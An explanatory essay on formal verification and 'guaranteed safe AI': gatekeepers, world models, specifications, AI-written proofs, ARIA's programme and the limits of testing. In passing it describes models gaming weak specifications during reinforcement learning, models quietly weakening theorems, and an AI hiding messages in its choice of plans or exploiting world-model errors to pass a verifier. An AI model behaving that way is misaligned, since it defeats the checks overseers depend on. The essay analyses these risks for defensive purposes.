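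The monitor has an easier task than the driver. It only needs to detect whether something solid is in the way, not whether it is a pedestrian, and radar or a laser scanner can do that without a learned model. But such a monitor may brake for a plastic bag, and it can't tell that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. Anticipating that requires predicting human behaviour, which brings back learned models and the need to check them.

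Refusing to answer could serve as a language model's brakes, but nobody has a formula for how close a conversation is to causing harm. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that a safety case must rest on the whole system, including an outer guard that can veto the network. Worden also claims that no useful general property of a large network can be proved from its weights, which is too strong, given what verifiers have proved about image networks. Worden's more serious point is that many harms depend on how people react. A guard that had to predict those reactions would be much harder to verify than one that compares two distances.

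### Deploying the program instead of the network

In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed building powerful AI systems that provably meet requirements people write down. They expected AI to do much of the work by finding proofs and helping to extract what networks have learned. They argued that no other approach guarantees control over such systems.

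In *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk, Tegmark proposes not deploying the most powerful networks. People would instead use them to discover algorithms, then have them write the algorithms as ordinary software with a proof of correctness. He calls this "vericoding", in contrast to vibe coding, where a person describes a program in plain English and accepts whatever code the AI writes. If a brilliant researcher invented a new way to steer a rocket, he says, we would ask for the code and verify it rather than put the researcher at the controls.

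A program can find the largest number in a list by reading the numbers one by one and keeping the largest so far, m. The proof that this works relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time round the loop. Here, the invariant is that m is the largest of the numbers read so far. This is true after the first number, and each step keeps it true. So when the program has read the whole list, however long it is, m is the largest number in it.

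Finding the right invariant can be hard, but checking it is routine. In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, the programmer supplies invariants and an automatic solver fills in much of the reasoning. Lean instead passes each step of a proof to a small program called a kernel, which accepts or rejects it. An AI can make any number of mistakes while searching for a proof, because the checker rejects faulty ones. Tegmark says a checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

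In practice, people have to trust a few things besides the checker. If a tool translates Rust into Lean before the proof starts, an error in the translation could make the theorem hold for the wrong program. A faulty compiler could also introduce errors after the proof. Developers can verify the compiler too, but no checker can establish that the specification is right.

### How quickly AI learned to write proofs

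Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues measured how often AI models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification (*A benchmark for vericoding*, 2025). They ran nine models on more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages. The models usually had five attempts, with error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | 18% | 27% |
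| Rust (with Verus) | 31% | 44% |
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |

Tegmark quotes the last column, which gives the models' combined results. According to the talk, success at verifying existing Dafny programs also rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The 68% was one model's score, but the 96% again combines several models. The best single model reached 89%, which is still a large improvement.

These figures are now badly out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) returned to 423 of the Lean tasks, on which GPT-5 had scored 22.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 24.6% under a similar procedure with its reasoning switched off. When it could reason, search a library of existing theorems and build on its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. Yao attributes the gain within ten calls to these three additions. Extra attempts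 do not explain it, because GPT-5.4 submitted fewer programs per task on average than the five that the original procedure allowed.

The cost also fell to about a dollar per proof. *VeriContest* (2026), published in May, is a benchmark of about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust. The best model at the time, given the program and its specification, could write an acceptable proof on its first attempt 14% of the time. By October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had reported proofs for every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them in 35 hours at a median cost of $1.20 each.

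The comparison isn't quite fair, because Opus 5.5 worked in Lean with the team's own tool and could submit each proof up to 40 times. But 71% of its proofs passed at the first official check. Serbanuta and colleagues also tested Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it failed on only one.

Other results support the same conclusion. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Opus 5 solved all 100 software-verification tasks in a test. In autumn 2026, AI agents at Anthropic and Axiom Math produced computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups.

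Large programs were still difficult for AI agents to write and verify in August 2026. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 43 whole code repositories with a total of 2,705 specifications. The best agent fully solved 27 of the repositories. Many of the failures involved properties that several modules have to maintain together, such as the consistency of a protocol. A safety proof for a system of verified parts needs such properties, because each part must guarantee what the next one assumes. Newer models have appeared since and could probably solve more of the repositories.

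### Proved correct and useless

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may poorly describe what people wanted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification only requires the result to be at least 0, so the verifier accepts a program that always returns 0.

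Stronger specifications can fail as well. The table shows what a useless program could return for the list 5, 3, 7 under various conditions.

| The specification requires the result to be | A program that meets it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | always returns 0 | 0 |
| at least as large as every number in the list | adds up the numbers, ignoring minus signs | 15 |
| one of the numbers in the list | returns the first number | 5 |
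| one of the numbers, and at least as large as every other | has to find the largest number | 7 |

Only the last specification is right. This is easy to see for a function that most programmers could write in a minute, but a mistake in a flight controller's specification is much harder to spot.

Weak specifications are also common. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system for writing verified code and found that the verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs for one set of short tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on their output, so 99.1% is a misleading measure of how many were proved correct. For those programs, the verifier checked such things as whether the program eventually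 stops, and the system relied on tests for the rest.

Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11% to 15% of its verified Rust programs failed hidden tests, depending on the benchmark. If the tests and tools were correct, the specifications for those programs omitted something the user wanted.

Training can make this worse. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes rewarding models whenever the Dafny verifier accepted their programs. Measured success rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. An AI may also change the specification. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an account of verifying part of a compiler with Claude, warns that language models sometimes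 quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Developers can prevent this by locking the theorem statement before the AI starts, as Serbanuta and colleagues did.

AI can help find some errors in specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet, or that the reference program violated it. The proofs exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. But a specification can be consistent, match the reference program and still describe the wrong thing. In May 2026, the best model on *VeriContest* wrote a correct program from a plain-English description 98% of the time but an adequate specification only 57% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but someone still has to decide whether the specification matches what people need.

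### What cheap proofs change

Formal verification used to take so much work that few projects attempted it. Donaldson (2026) gives the example of the operating-system kernel seL4, which has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof. When its developers added one feature, updating the proofs took about a person-year.

AI removes much of this labour. The compiler proof in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* has about 7,800 lines and took four days, while the same researcher had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand. Donaldson expects AI to repair proofs when programs change and to build the tools that connect verifiers to real programming languages, but is less sure that it will overcome the limits of fully automatic verification, since a more capable model can't reduce the number of states a system can be in.

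AI that writes proofs helps ordinary software more than neural networks. A programmer usually has a reason to believe that a program works, such as the invariant in the search for the largest number, and an AI can turn that reason into a proof. A trained network comes with no such reason, so researchers have to find one in the weights, which they have managed only for toy tasks so far. Easier proofs therefore strengthen the case for replacing a network with ordinary software where software can do the job.

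### Which tasks could verified software take over?

A task suits this approach if people can specify a good result without having a program that produces it. Parsing, which turns a file or message into structured data, is a good example. Developers can require that a parser recovers exactly what the sender encoded, rejects anything malformed and never reads memory outside the message. They should also limit its running time, since a parser could meet all three conditions and still be too slow to use.

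Controllers are good candidates for verification when engineers have a reliable model of the machine. The bus monitor is a small program of this kind, so an AI could write a more sophisticated one together with its proof. Cryptographic software is another strong candidate because mathematicians have already defined the functions it must compute. A proof can show that the code computes them correctly, but not that the underlying cipher is unbreakable. Tegmark's group is working on verifying the messaging app Signal. Tan's benchmark, based on a cryptography library that Signal uses, gave weak early results in May 2026, before the recent improvements in AI-written proofs.

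For much of what people use frontier AI for, such as talking with a frightened patient or getting advice about whether to accept a job, nobody can write an exact condition for a good result. Exact checks exist for only some research. A mathematician can let an opaque model search for a proof and have a checker examine the result, so the search itself needs no guarantee. A biologist who asks for a promising drug has no such checker and must test the candidate in the laboratory.

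Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into verified code. This is plausible for algorithms, which people also learn to write down, but less convincing for perception and judgement. For example, people recognise faces easily but have never been able to write a program that does it from their own knowledge. Copying a network's weights into a program would not help, because the program would be just as opaque.

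Verified software can make an opaque model safer to use. If an AI agent books travel, a small program can enforce a spending limit on every payment, and a proof can show that no sequence of requests gets around it. The agent could still book the wrong flight within its budget.

Developers can also verify the software that runs the model. Donaldson and colleagues have started a project called Keystone to verify the systems that serve language models to many users at once. The central task of these systems is unusually easy to specify precisely for software of this size. Each next token must come from a fixed mathematical function of the model's weights and the preceding text. The project also aims to rule out faults that would leak one customer's data to another. Verifying this software does not check the content of the model's answers, however, so a verified system could still deliver dangerous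 medical advice.

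## Would guaranteed-safe designs give frontier AI a proof of safety?

In both the spending limit on a travel agent and the braking monitor on a bus, an opaque model proposes an action and a small trusted program decides whether to allow it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes building the most capable AI systems this way. It argues that powerful AI should meet safety standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and questions whether testing alone can show that a system meets them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

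### Checking plans instead of networks

The term "guaranteed safe AI" refers to a family of designs with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier takes an action that the AI proposes and tries to prove that its effects, according to the world model, meet the specification. If it can't, it may still prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

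Suppose an AI system controls how much water leaves a reservoir that can hold 1,000 units and now holds 900. According to the world model, inflow will be between 10 and 30 units an hour. The specification requires that the reservoir doesn't overflow in the next six hours. If the AI proposes to release 20 units an hour, the reservoir gains at most 10 units an hour and ends at 960 or less, so the verifier approves the plan. If the AI proposes to release only 10 units an hour, the level could reach 1,020, so the verifier rejects the plan.

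The AI may have used billions of weights to find a schedule that also produces the most electricity, but checking the schedule takes one line of arithmetic. A proof about the network itself would have to cover every plan it could propose. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore allow the network to remain opaque. The operators could replace the network with a newer one and keep the same world model, specification and verifier, so most of the work is done only once.

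A world model can also be simpler than a good policy. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a program that plays chess well. Dalrymple and colleagues use this comparison to argue that people may find it easier to write an understandable world model than an understandable policy, though they add that this will vary between domains.

The world model also lets people specify safety in terms of positions and speeds instead of pixels, as in "the car never hits a pedestrian." But if a camera and a neural network supply the pedestrians' positions, the perception problem remains, because the world model may start from the wrong state.

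### How strong each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it. These are some of the grades:

| Part | Low grade | Middle grade | High grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: an opaque simulator learned from data | 3: causal models, perhaps written with AI, that experts have fully audited | 4: a model formally verified against the laws of physics |
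| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: plain-language rules that an opaque AI interprets | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks recognise some concepts | 6: hand-written conditions that cover safety comprehensively |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

At level 5, the designers need no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. A proof that a program returns the largest number in a list comes close, since it depends only on the computer working. Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification, which would encode everything people might want in every context.

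A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or higher. Sound verifiers for trees and small networks already reach level 9 for the properties they check, and AI can now write many proofs that used to require specialists. Researchers have made much less progress on world models and specifications for anything that involves people. A design can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. But when those people affect the outcome, the guarantee is only as good as the looser model.

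### When the world model is wrong

If a storm brought 45 units an hour, the reservoir would rise to 1,050 units under the approved plan and overflow, even though the verifier had made no mistake. The value of a proof therefore depends on how likely the world model is to be wrong.

Suppose a verifier proves that a plan causes harm with probability at most 0.001 if the world model is right, and the model is wrong in some relevant way with probability 0.05. The proof gives no assurance when the model is wrong, so the worst case is that harm is then certain. The overall limit is

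0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05095, or about 0.051.

Nearly all of this limit comes from the world model. Reducing the 0.001 to zero with a perfect proof would lower the limit only to 0.05, while a world model that was wrong a tenth as often would lower it to about 0.006.

The 0.05 is also the number that nobody can prove. Engineers have to estimate it from how often such models have failed before, and the estimate is reliable only if future conditions resemble past ones. The design was supposed to avoid this weakness of testing, which now affects only one part of the system.

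Errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000.

One remedy is to approve only short plans. A 24-hour version of the reservoir plan would fail the check, because the level could reach 1,140, but the operators can approve six hours at a time and measure the level before each new plan. Dividing 1,000 steps into short plans gives a monitor the chance to notice an error before it causes harm, though it doesn't make the world model more accurate. With 45 units flowing in and 20 flowing out, the reservoir takes four hours to fill, so if a monitor detects the excess after one hour, the operators have three hours to open a spillway.

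Errors in the world model can be more dangerous when the AI is capable, because it searches for plans that the model predicts will turn out well. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on learned world models, warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the model omits a harmful side effect from one plan in a hundred, which gives those plans unusually good scores. A plan picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of them, but an AI that compares 1,000 plans and proposes the one with the best score will almost certainly propose one of them. An AI that was trying to cause harm could look for such plans deliberately. The error rate that engineers measure on ordinary plans may therefore be far lower than the rate among plans that reach the verifier.

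Developers also use the term "world model" for neural networks that predict how a scene will change and help to train robots and self-driving cars. These networks have become much better at prediction, but Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* why that is not enough for a safety case. A network may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but engineers need to know how the risk changes if visibility gets worse while the car is driving, which is a causal question. They also need to know the limits within which the predictions hold, and such networks don't usually provide them.

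### Can anyone model biology or society?

The critic Andrew Dickson argues that nobody has adequate models of the things that matter most. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers several of his points. Nora Ammann, who wrote it, also worked on the original paper.

Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson argues that for a new virus or a piece of misinformation, people lack both a good enough model and enough data about the starting conditions. He concludes that we should not expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, or chatbots with proofs that they will never misinform.

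Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, which includes everything that could happen and perhaps many things that could not. The range of 10 to 30 units for the reservoir is meant to be such an overapproximation. Ammann argues that proving a virus can't infect a person wouldn't require simulating a human body. It would be enough to compare every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus enter.

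Ammann accepts that this check would also block some useful gene therapies. The check could still be valuable, but a proof would need a reliable limit on how any two proteins can interact, and a program that usually predicts interactions correctly does not provide one. The check also covers only one kind of harm, since a virus that destroyed wheat would pass it. Ammann concedes that the wider defence system built around the check is too hard for current capabilities.

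Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, suggests in a comment on Ammann's reply that a biosafety board could list the permitted sequences, and the machine would make only those. The proof would then have to cover only the machine, not the biology. This is much more practical, but the board would have to decide what is safe without a proof, and a researcher with a new sequence would have to wait for the board's approval.

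People are harder to model than proteins. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by the set of things they might do, without probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe whichever of them the person does. For a pedestrian, the set might contain every path they could take at up to three metres per second, and a car can avoid all of those. For someone reading an AI's answer, the set would include almost anything a person can do, so the verifier could approve almost no answers.

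Ammann similarly thinks guaranteed safe AI suits domains that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. He considers it less suitable where the result depends on what particular people do, unless their behaviour averages out, and does not consider it a promising way to make chatbots safe. This restriction answers much of Dickson's criticism by excluding the cases that worried him most.

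### Does the design only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes a broader objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that the design only moves the problem into the world model, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong and how likely it is.

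Both Ammann and Dalrymple's group reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can examine and challenge them. Dalrymple's group also argues that if nobody can build a good enough world model, presumably no method can ensure that the system meets its specification. This claim is too strong, because trials can show that a drug is reasonably safe before anyone can model what it does in the body.

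Checking a model of the world instead of the AI itself can still be worthwhile if the model is easier to check. A model of a reservoir is easier, because engineers have long records of rainfall and can calculate the water level with simple arithmetic. But a model of how voters would react to an AI's advice is at least as hard to check as the AI.

The talk also describes the weights of large models as intractable to reason about. Ammann largely agrees, and so does Omohundro about today's transformers. But both point out that the gatekeeper, the verifier that stands between the AI and the world, doesn't have to reason about the weights.

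A very capable AI could also hide information in a plan that passes every check. If 1,024 release schedules are safe, the AI's choice among them can carry a ten-bit message to someone who knows the code. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only one that meets the conditions. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. The reservoir's operators could ask for the cheapest safe schedule, with a fixed rule for ties. But an essay or a business strategy has no unique best version, and one reader of the reply asked what share of economically valuable work would allow such proofs.

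Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded. In the discussion below the reply, he complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the idea is feasible, but about current and near-future AI in general when arguing that it matters. This is a fair criticism of the original paper, whose examples include a household robot, a medical agent with a model of the human body and an AI that stabilises the climate, though Ammann's domains are much narrower.

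Ammann argues that narrow uses could still matter a great deal. Verified power grids, water supplies and software would limit the damage that a malicious person or a runaway AI could do, and many narrow applications could together cover a large part of the economy. This is a good reason to fund the work, but protecting society from unsafe AI does not prove that a frontier system is safe.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues, less convincingly, that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if one believed in the guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is. He also called the proposal vaporware and asked for a demonstration. A defender answered that less than a year had passed since the paper came out.

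### What ARIA's programme has produced

The most direct attempt at a demonstration comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Its £59 million programme, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, started in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. According to the current programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

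ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. Other teams would apply the resulting gatekeeper to problems such as balancing energy networks and designing clinical trials. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and put the money into tools for modelling and verification instead. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. AI's progress at writing proofs in 2026 suggests that this prediction was reasonable.

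ARIA then dropped the planned second phase, which would have applied the work to physical systems. That phase was meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than the usual general-purpose chat interface. It relied on the assumption that developers would not make AI with dangerous dual uses openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann, who has taken over as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity and will end in late 2027.

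Much of its work so far is foundational. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, many of them on mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Ammann's thesis also gives an important role to neural certificates, which are formulas that an AI searches for and a small program checks. For example, a certificate could be a measure of a power grid's distance from normal operation that provably shrinks at every step until it reaches zero. The grid must then return to normal, even if it is controlled by a neural network whose reasoning nobody can follow.

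ARIA gives the most detail about an application to medicine supply chains. A team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and is working with companies to test AI tools. ARIA's account includes no measured safety guarantee. In early December 2026, ARIA was inviting more teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, after which a separate team attacks each system. It had not yet announced the winners of an earlier call.

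Older projects provide better evidence for parts of the idea. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. But those components were ordinary software. The F-16 experiments with black-box Simplex come closer to the whole design, but their world model only has to describe how aircraft move. None of these projects has put a general-purpose frontier model behind a gatekeeper and proved a limit on the harm it can do.

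### No rulebook can approve every safe program

Some AI systems act by writing programs, and the gatekeeper must decide from the code whether a program may run. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) presents a theorem about gatekeepers that approve a program only if there is a certificate for it, meaning a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. The theorem states that no such gatekeeper can approve all the safe programs without also approving some unsafe ones. In the simplest case, a program is safe if it never performs a forbidden action, such as opening a vault.

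The proof relies on the halting problem. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it and opens the safe if it finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. Suppose every safe program had a certificate and no unsafe one did. A program could then determine whether any computation finishes by running it while searching for a certificate, because either the computation would finish or the search would find a certificate. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every computation.

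Such programs can look ordinary. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. Violations are easier to confirm, because running an unsafe program long enough will always reveal one. For some other rules, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", no gatekeeper can confirm every violation either.

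A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for that long. But a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes take about as long as the time limit. If it were always much faster, a program could run a copy of it, get the verdict on itself and do the opposite before time ran out.

None of this rules out guaranteed safe AI, because a gatekeeper has to refuse every unsafe program but only has to approve enough safe ones to be useful. For example, it could approve only programs that don't contain the command to open the safe. It would then refuse a harmless program in which the command is in a branch that never runs, but it would never approve an unsafe one. Linux uses a more sophisticated check of this kind, the eBPF verifier, which accepts extensions to the operating system's core only if it can prove them safe.

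Pérez-Acle also measured how often such checks fail to approve something safe. On very small machines, the crudest check, which only looks for the forbidden command, admitted 71.9% of the safe ones with three internal states but only 47.3% of those with five. More careful methods did much better. They reached a verdict about safety for 98.2% of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions and were never wrong. In a sample of 2.2 million longer random programs, only a few delayed their violations for long. These results suggest that the hardest cases are mostly ones that somebody constructs on purpose, although real agents don't write random programs.

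An AI can also improve its chance of approval by writing programs that are easy to check, such as ones with a loop that runs at most 100 times instead of one that might never end. An uncooperative AI can write programs whose safety the gatekeeper can't determine, but the gatekeeper will refuse them. The theorem is therefore less of a threat to the proposal than a poor world model is. The theorem also assumes that someone has already defined the forbidden action, which is easy for a command that opens a safe and much harder for harm.

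### What a gatekeeper needs from the three premises

The specification premise holds for the reservoir, where safety means keeping the level at or below 1,000 units. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a good specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because the same advice may help one person and injure another. They consider forbidding advice that the AI believes is harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs.

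A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, may match people's judgement in ordinary conversations but stop matching it once a capable AI optimises against the substitute. The same can happen to a world model. AI could help by searching for cases where two proposed specifications conflict, and people could then decide which one they meant.

The verification premise is stronger. The verifier checks one plan against a world model that people designed for the purpose, so the AI's size no longer matters. The check can still become too slow if the plan is a long program or the world model has very many possible states. The verifier then returns no answer, and the gatekeeper has to reject the plan.

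The accuracy premise still matters because of refusals. An opaque AI behind a gatekeeper can propose actions as well as before, but the system can carry out only those with a proof. With 900 units in the reservoir and up to 180 flowing in over six hours, the operators must release at least 80 to guarantee that the reservoir stays within its limit. If only 90 flow in, no release was needed, and they have lost 80 units they could have kept for a dry month. A forecast that narrowed the inflow to between 10 and 20 units an hour would reduce the required release to 20. But a narrower range is more likely to be wrong, so the operators can save water only by accepting a weaker guarantee or paying for better forecasts.

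For a reservoir or a power grid, the loss of capability may be small enough to accept. A general-purpose assistant would lose most of its usefulness, because hardly any of its answers could be proved harmless. A company that imposed this restriction on its own products would probably lose customers to one that did not, which is why the original programme wanted wide agreement on gatekeepers. Developers could restore some of the lost capability by passing refused actions to a person for approval, but the proof would not cover anything the person approved.

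## How should one decide when no verifiable model can do the task?

A gatekeeper that approves only provably safe plans suits the operators of a reservoir, but it is no use to a hospital that wants software to look for tumours in X-ray images. Nobody can define "shows a tumour" in pixels, and the accurate models are opaque. The hospital can leave the task to people, narrow the task until a verifiable model is good enough, use the opaque model because it does well in tests, or wait for better methods. A company with a new frontier model has the same options.

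### Refuse, narrow, test or wait

People can explain a decision and take responsibility for it. They also make different mistakes from one another. If a hundred hospitals use the same network and it misses a certain kind of tumour, all hundred miss it, whereas a hundred radiologists probably would not all miss it. But nobody has proved that radiologists are reliable either, so a hospital has to compare how often the network and the radiologists miss tumours. Rudin's argument for interpretable models does not settle which to use when no interpretable model is accurate enough.

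Engineers have long held that tests are not enough for some systems. Johnson and Butler of NASA wrote in *Design for Validation* that life-critical computers, such as those in airliners, need formal validation, which is feasible only if engineers design the system for it. Taken strictly, this means that a network nobody can verify should not have final control over an aircraft.

It is also an argument for narrowing the task. For example, the shuttle bus's braking monitor cannot anticipate children running out in front of the bus, but a fence along the route would keep them from doing so. Similarly, a company could restrict a language model to 200 approved replies and prove that customers never receive any other text. The model might still choose the wrong reply, and customers with unusual questions would get no useful answer. But the company would know what it had given up, which is harder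 to know with a model that might fail anywhere.

The main argument for using an opaque model is the same as the one for prescribing aspirin before anyone understood how it worked. Patients care whether a treatment works better than the alternative, and a good experiment can show that without a proof.

Waiting makes most sense when a mistake would be irreversible. In September 2026, OpenAI said it doubted that the industry had solved its safety problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed keeping unreleased frontier models inside the company, or even pausing training, according to Axios reporting relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic 内部出现分歧* (郑, 2026).

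Keeping a model in-house may remove less risk than it seems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through use by outside customers. Waiting also helps only if something relevant will change in the meantime. Someone who put off verifying ordinary software until 2026 would have saved much labour, because AI now writes many of the proofs. For a chatbot, the main thing missing is a specification of a harmless answer, which faster provers will not supply. Anyone who proposes waiting should therefore specify what change they expect.

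### What failure-free tests can show

The limit of about 3/n on errors in the bus's distance estimates comes from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run it n times without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.003, the chance of 1,000 clean tests would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A failure rate of 0.003 or more would therefore make the clean record surprising, and the testers can rule it out with 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit solves

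(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the testers see one failure instead of none, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The same rule works for hours of operation:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 300 | 12.5 days | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
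| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A reasonable amount of testing can therefore establish moderate reliability, but not the very low failure rates that people expect of aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

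Fixing the bugs that tests reveal doesn't solve this problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, repairs reduced one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six versions. A flight computer that reads ten inputs a second would need a rate of about three failures per thousand trillion inputs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that one can scientifically claim only relatively modest reliability for software.

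Butler and Finelli find an exception. If a program receives only one input a month and testers can check each response in a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would show whether it meets the same standard. Testing a flight computer is hopeless because the computer makes so many decisions and hardly any of them are allowed to be wrong. But the exception also requires testers to know the right answer immediately, and for many decisions they don't.

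All these figures assume that the tests are independent and that real use resembles them. A thousand photographs of the same street provide much less evidence than photographs of a thousand streets. If the tests included no snow, the limit of 3/n doesn't apply to the failure rate in snow. An attacker deliberately makes real use differ from the tests by searching for an input that fails, even if only one in a billion does. A proof doesn't depend on these assumptions for the inputs it covers.

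### A trial of breast screening with AI

In breast screening, researchers could largely meet these conditions. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The software, Transpara, is a convolutional neural network. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. It also helped the radiologists make their decisions. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan.

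| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

By these percentages, radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without it, in groups of about 53,000 women each. The difference in detection rates is statistically significant (p = 0.031). At these rates, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would detect about 140 fewer cancers at screening for each year it waited for a verifiable model.

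This doesn't mean that 140 women would die, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and doctors would find others in time when symptoms appeared. This is one reason to look at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of 20%, which they narrowly did. The trial gives strong evidence that the AI is no worse and good evidence that it finds more cancers, but it did not measure deaths.

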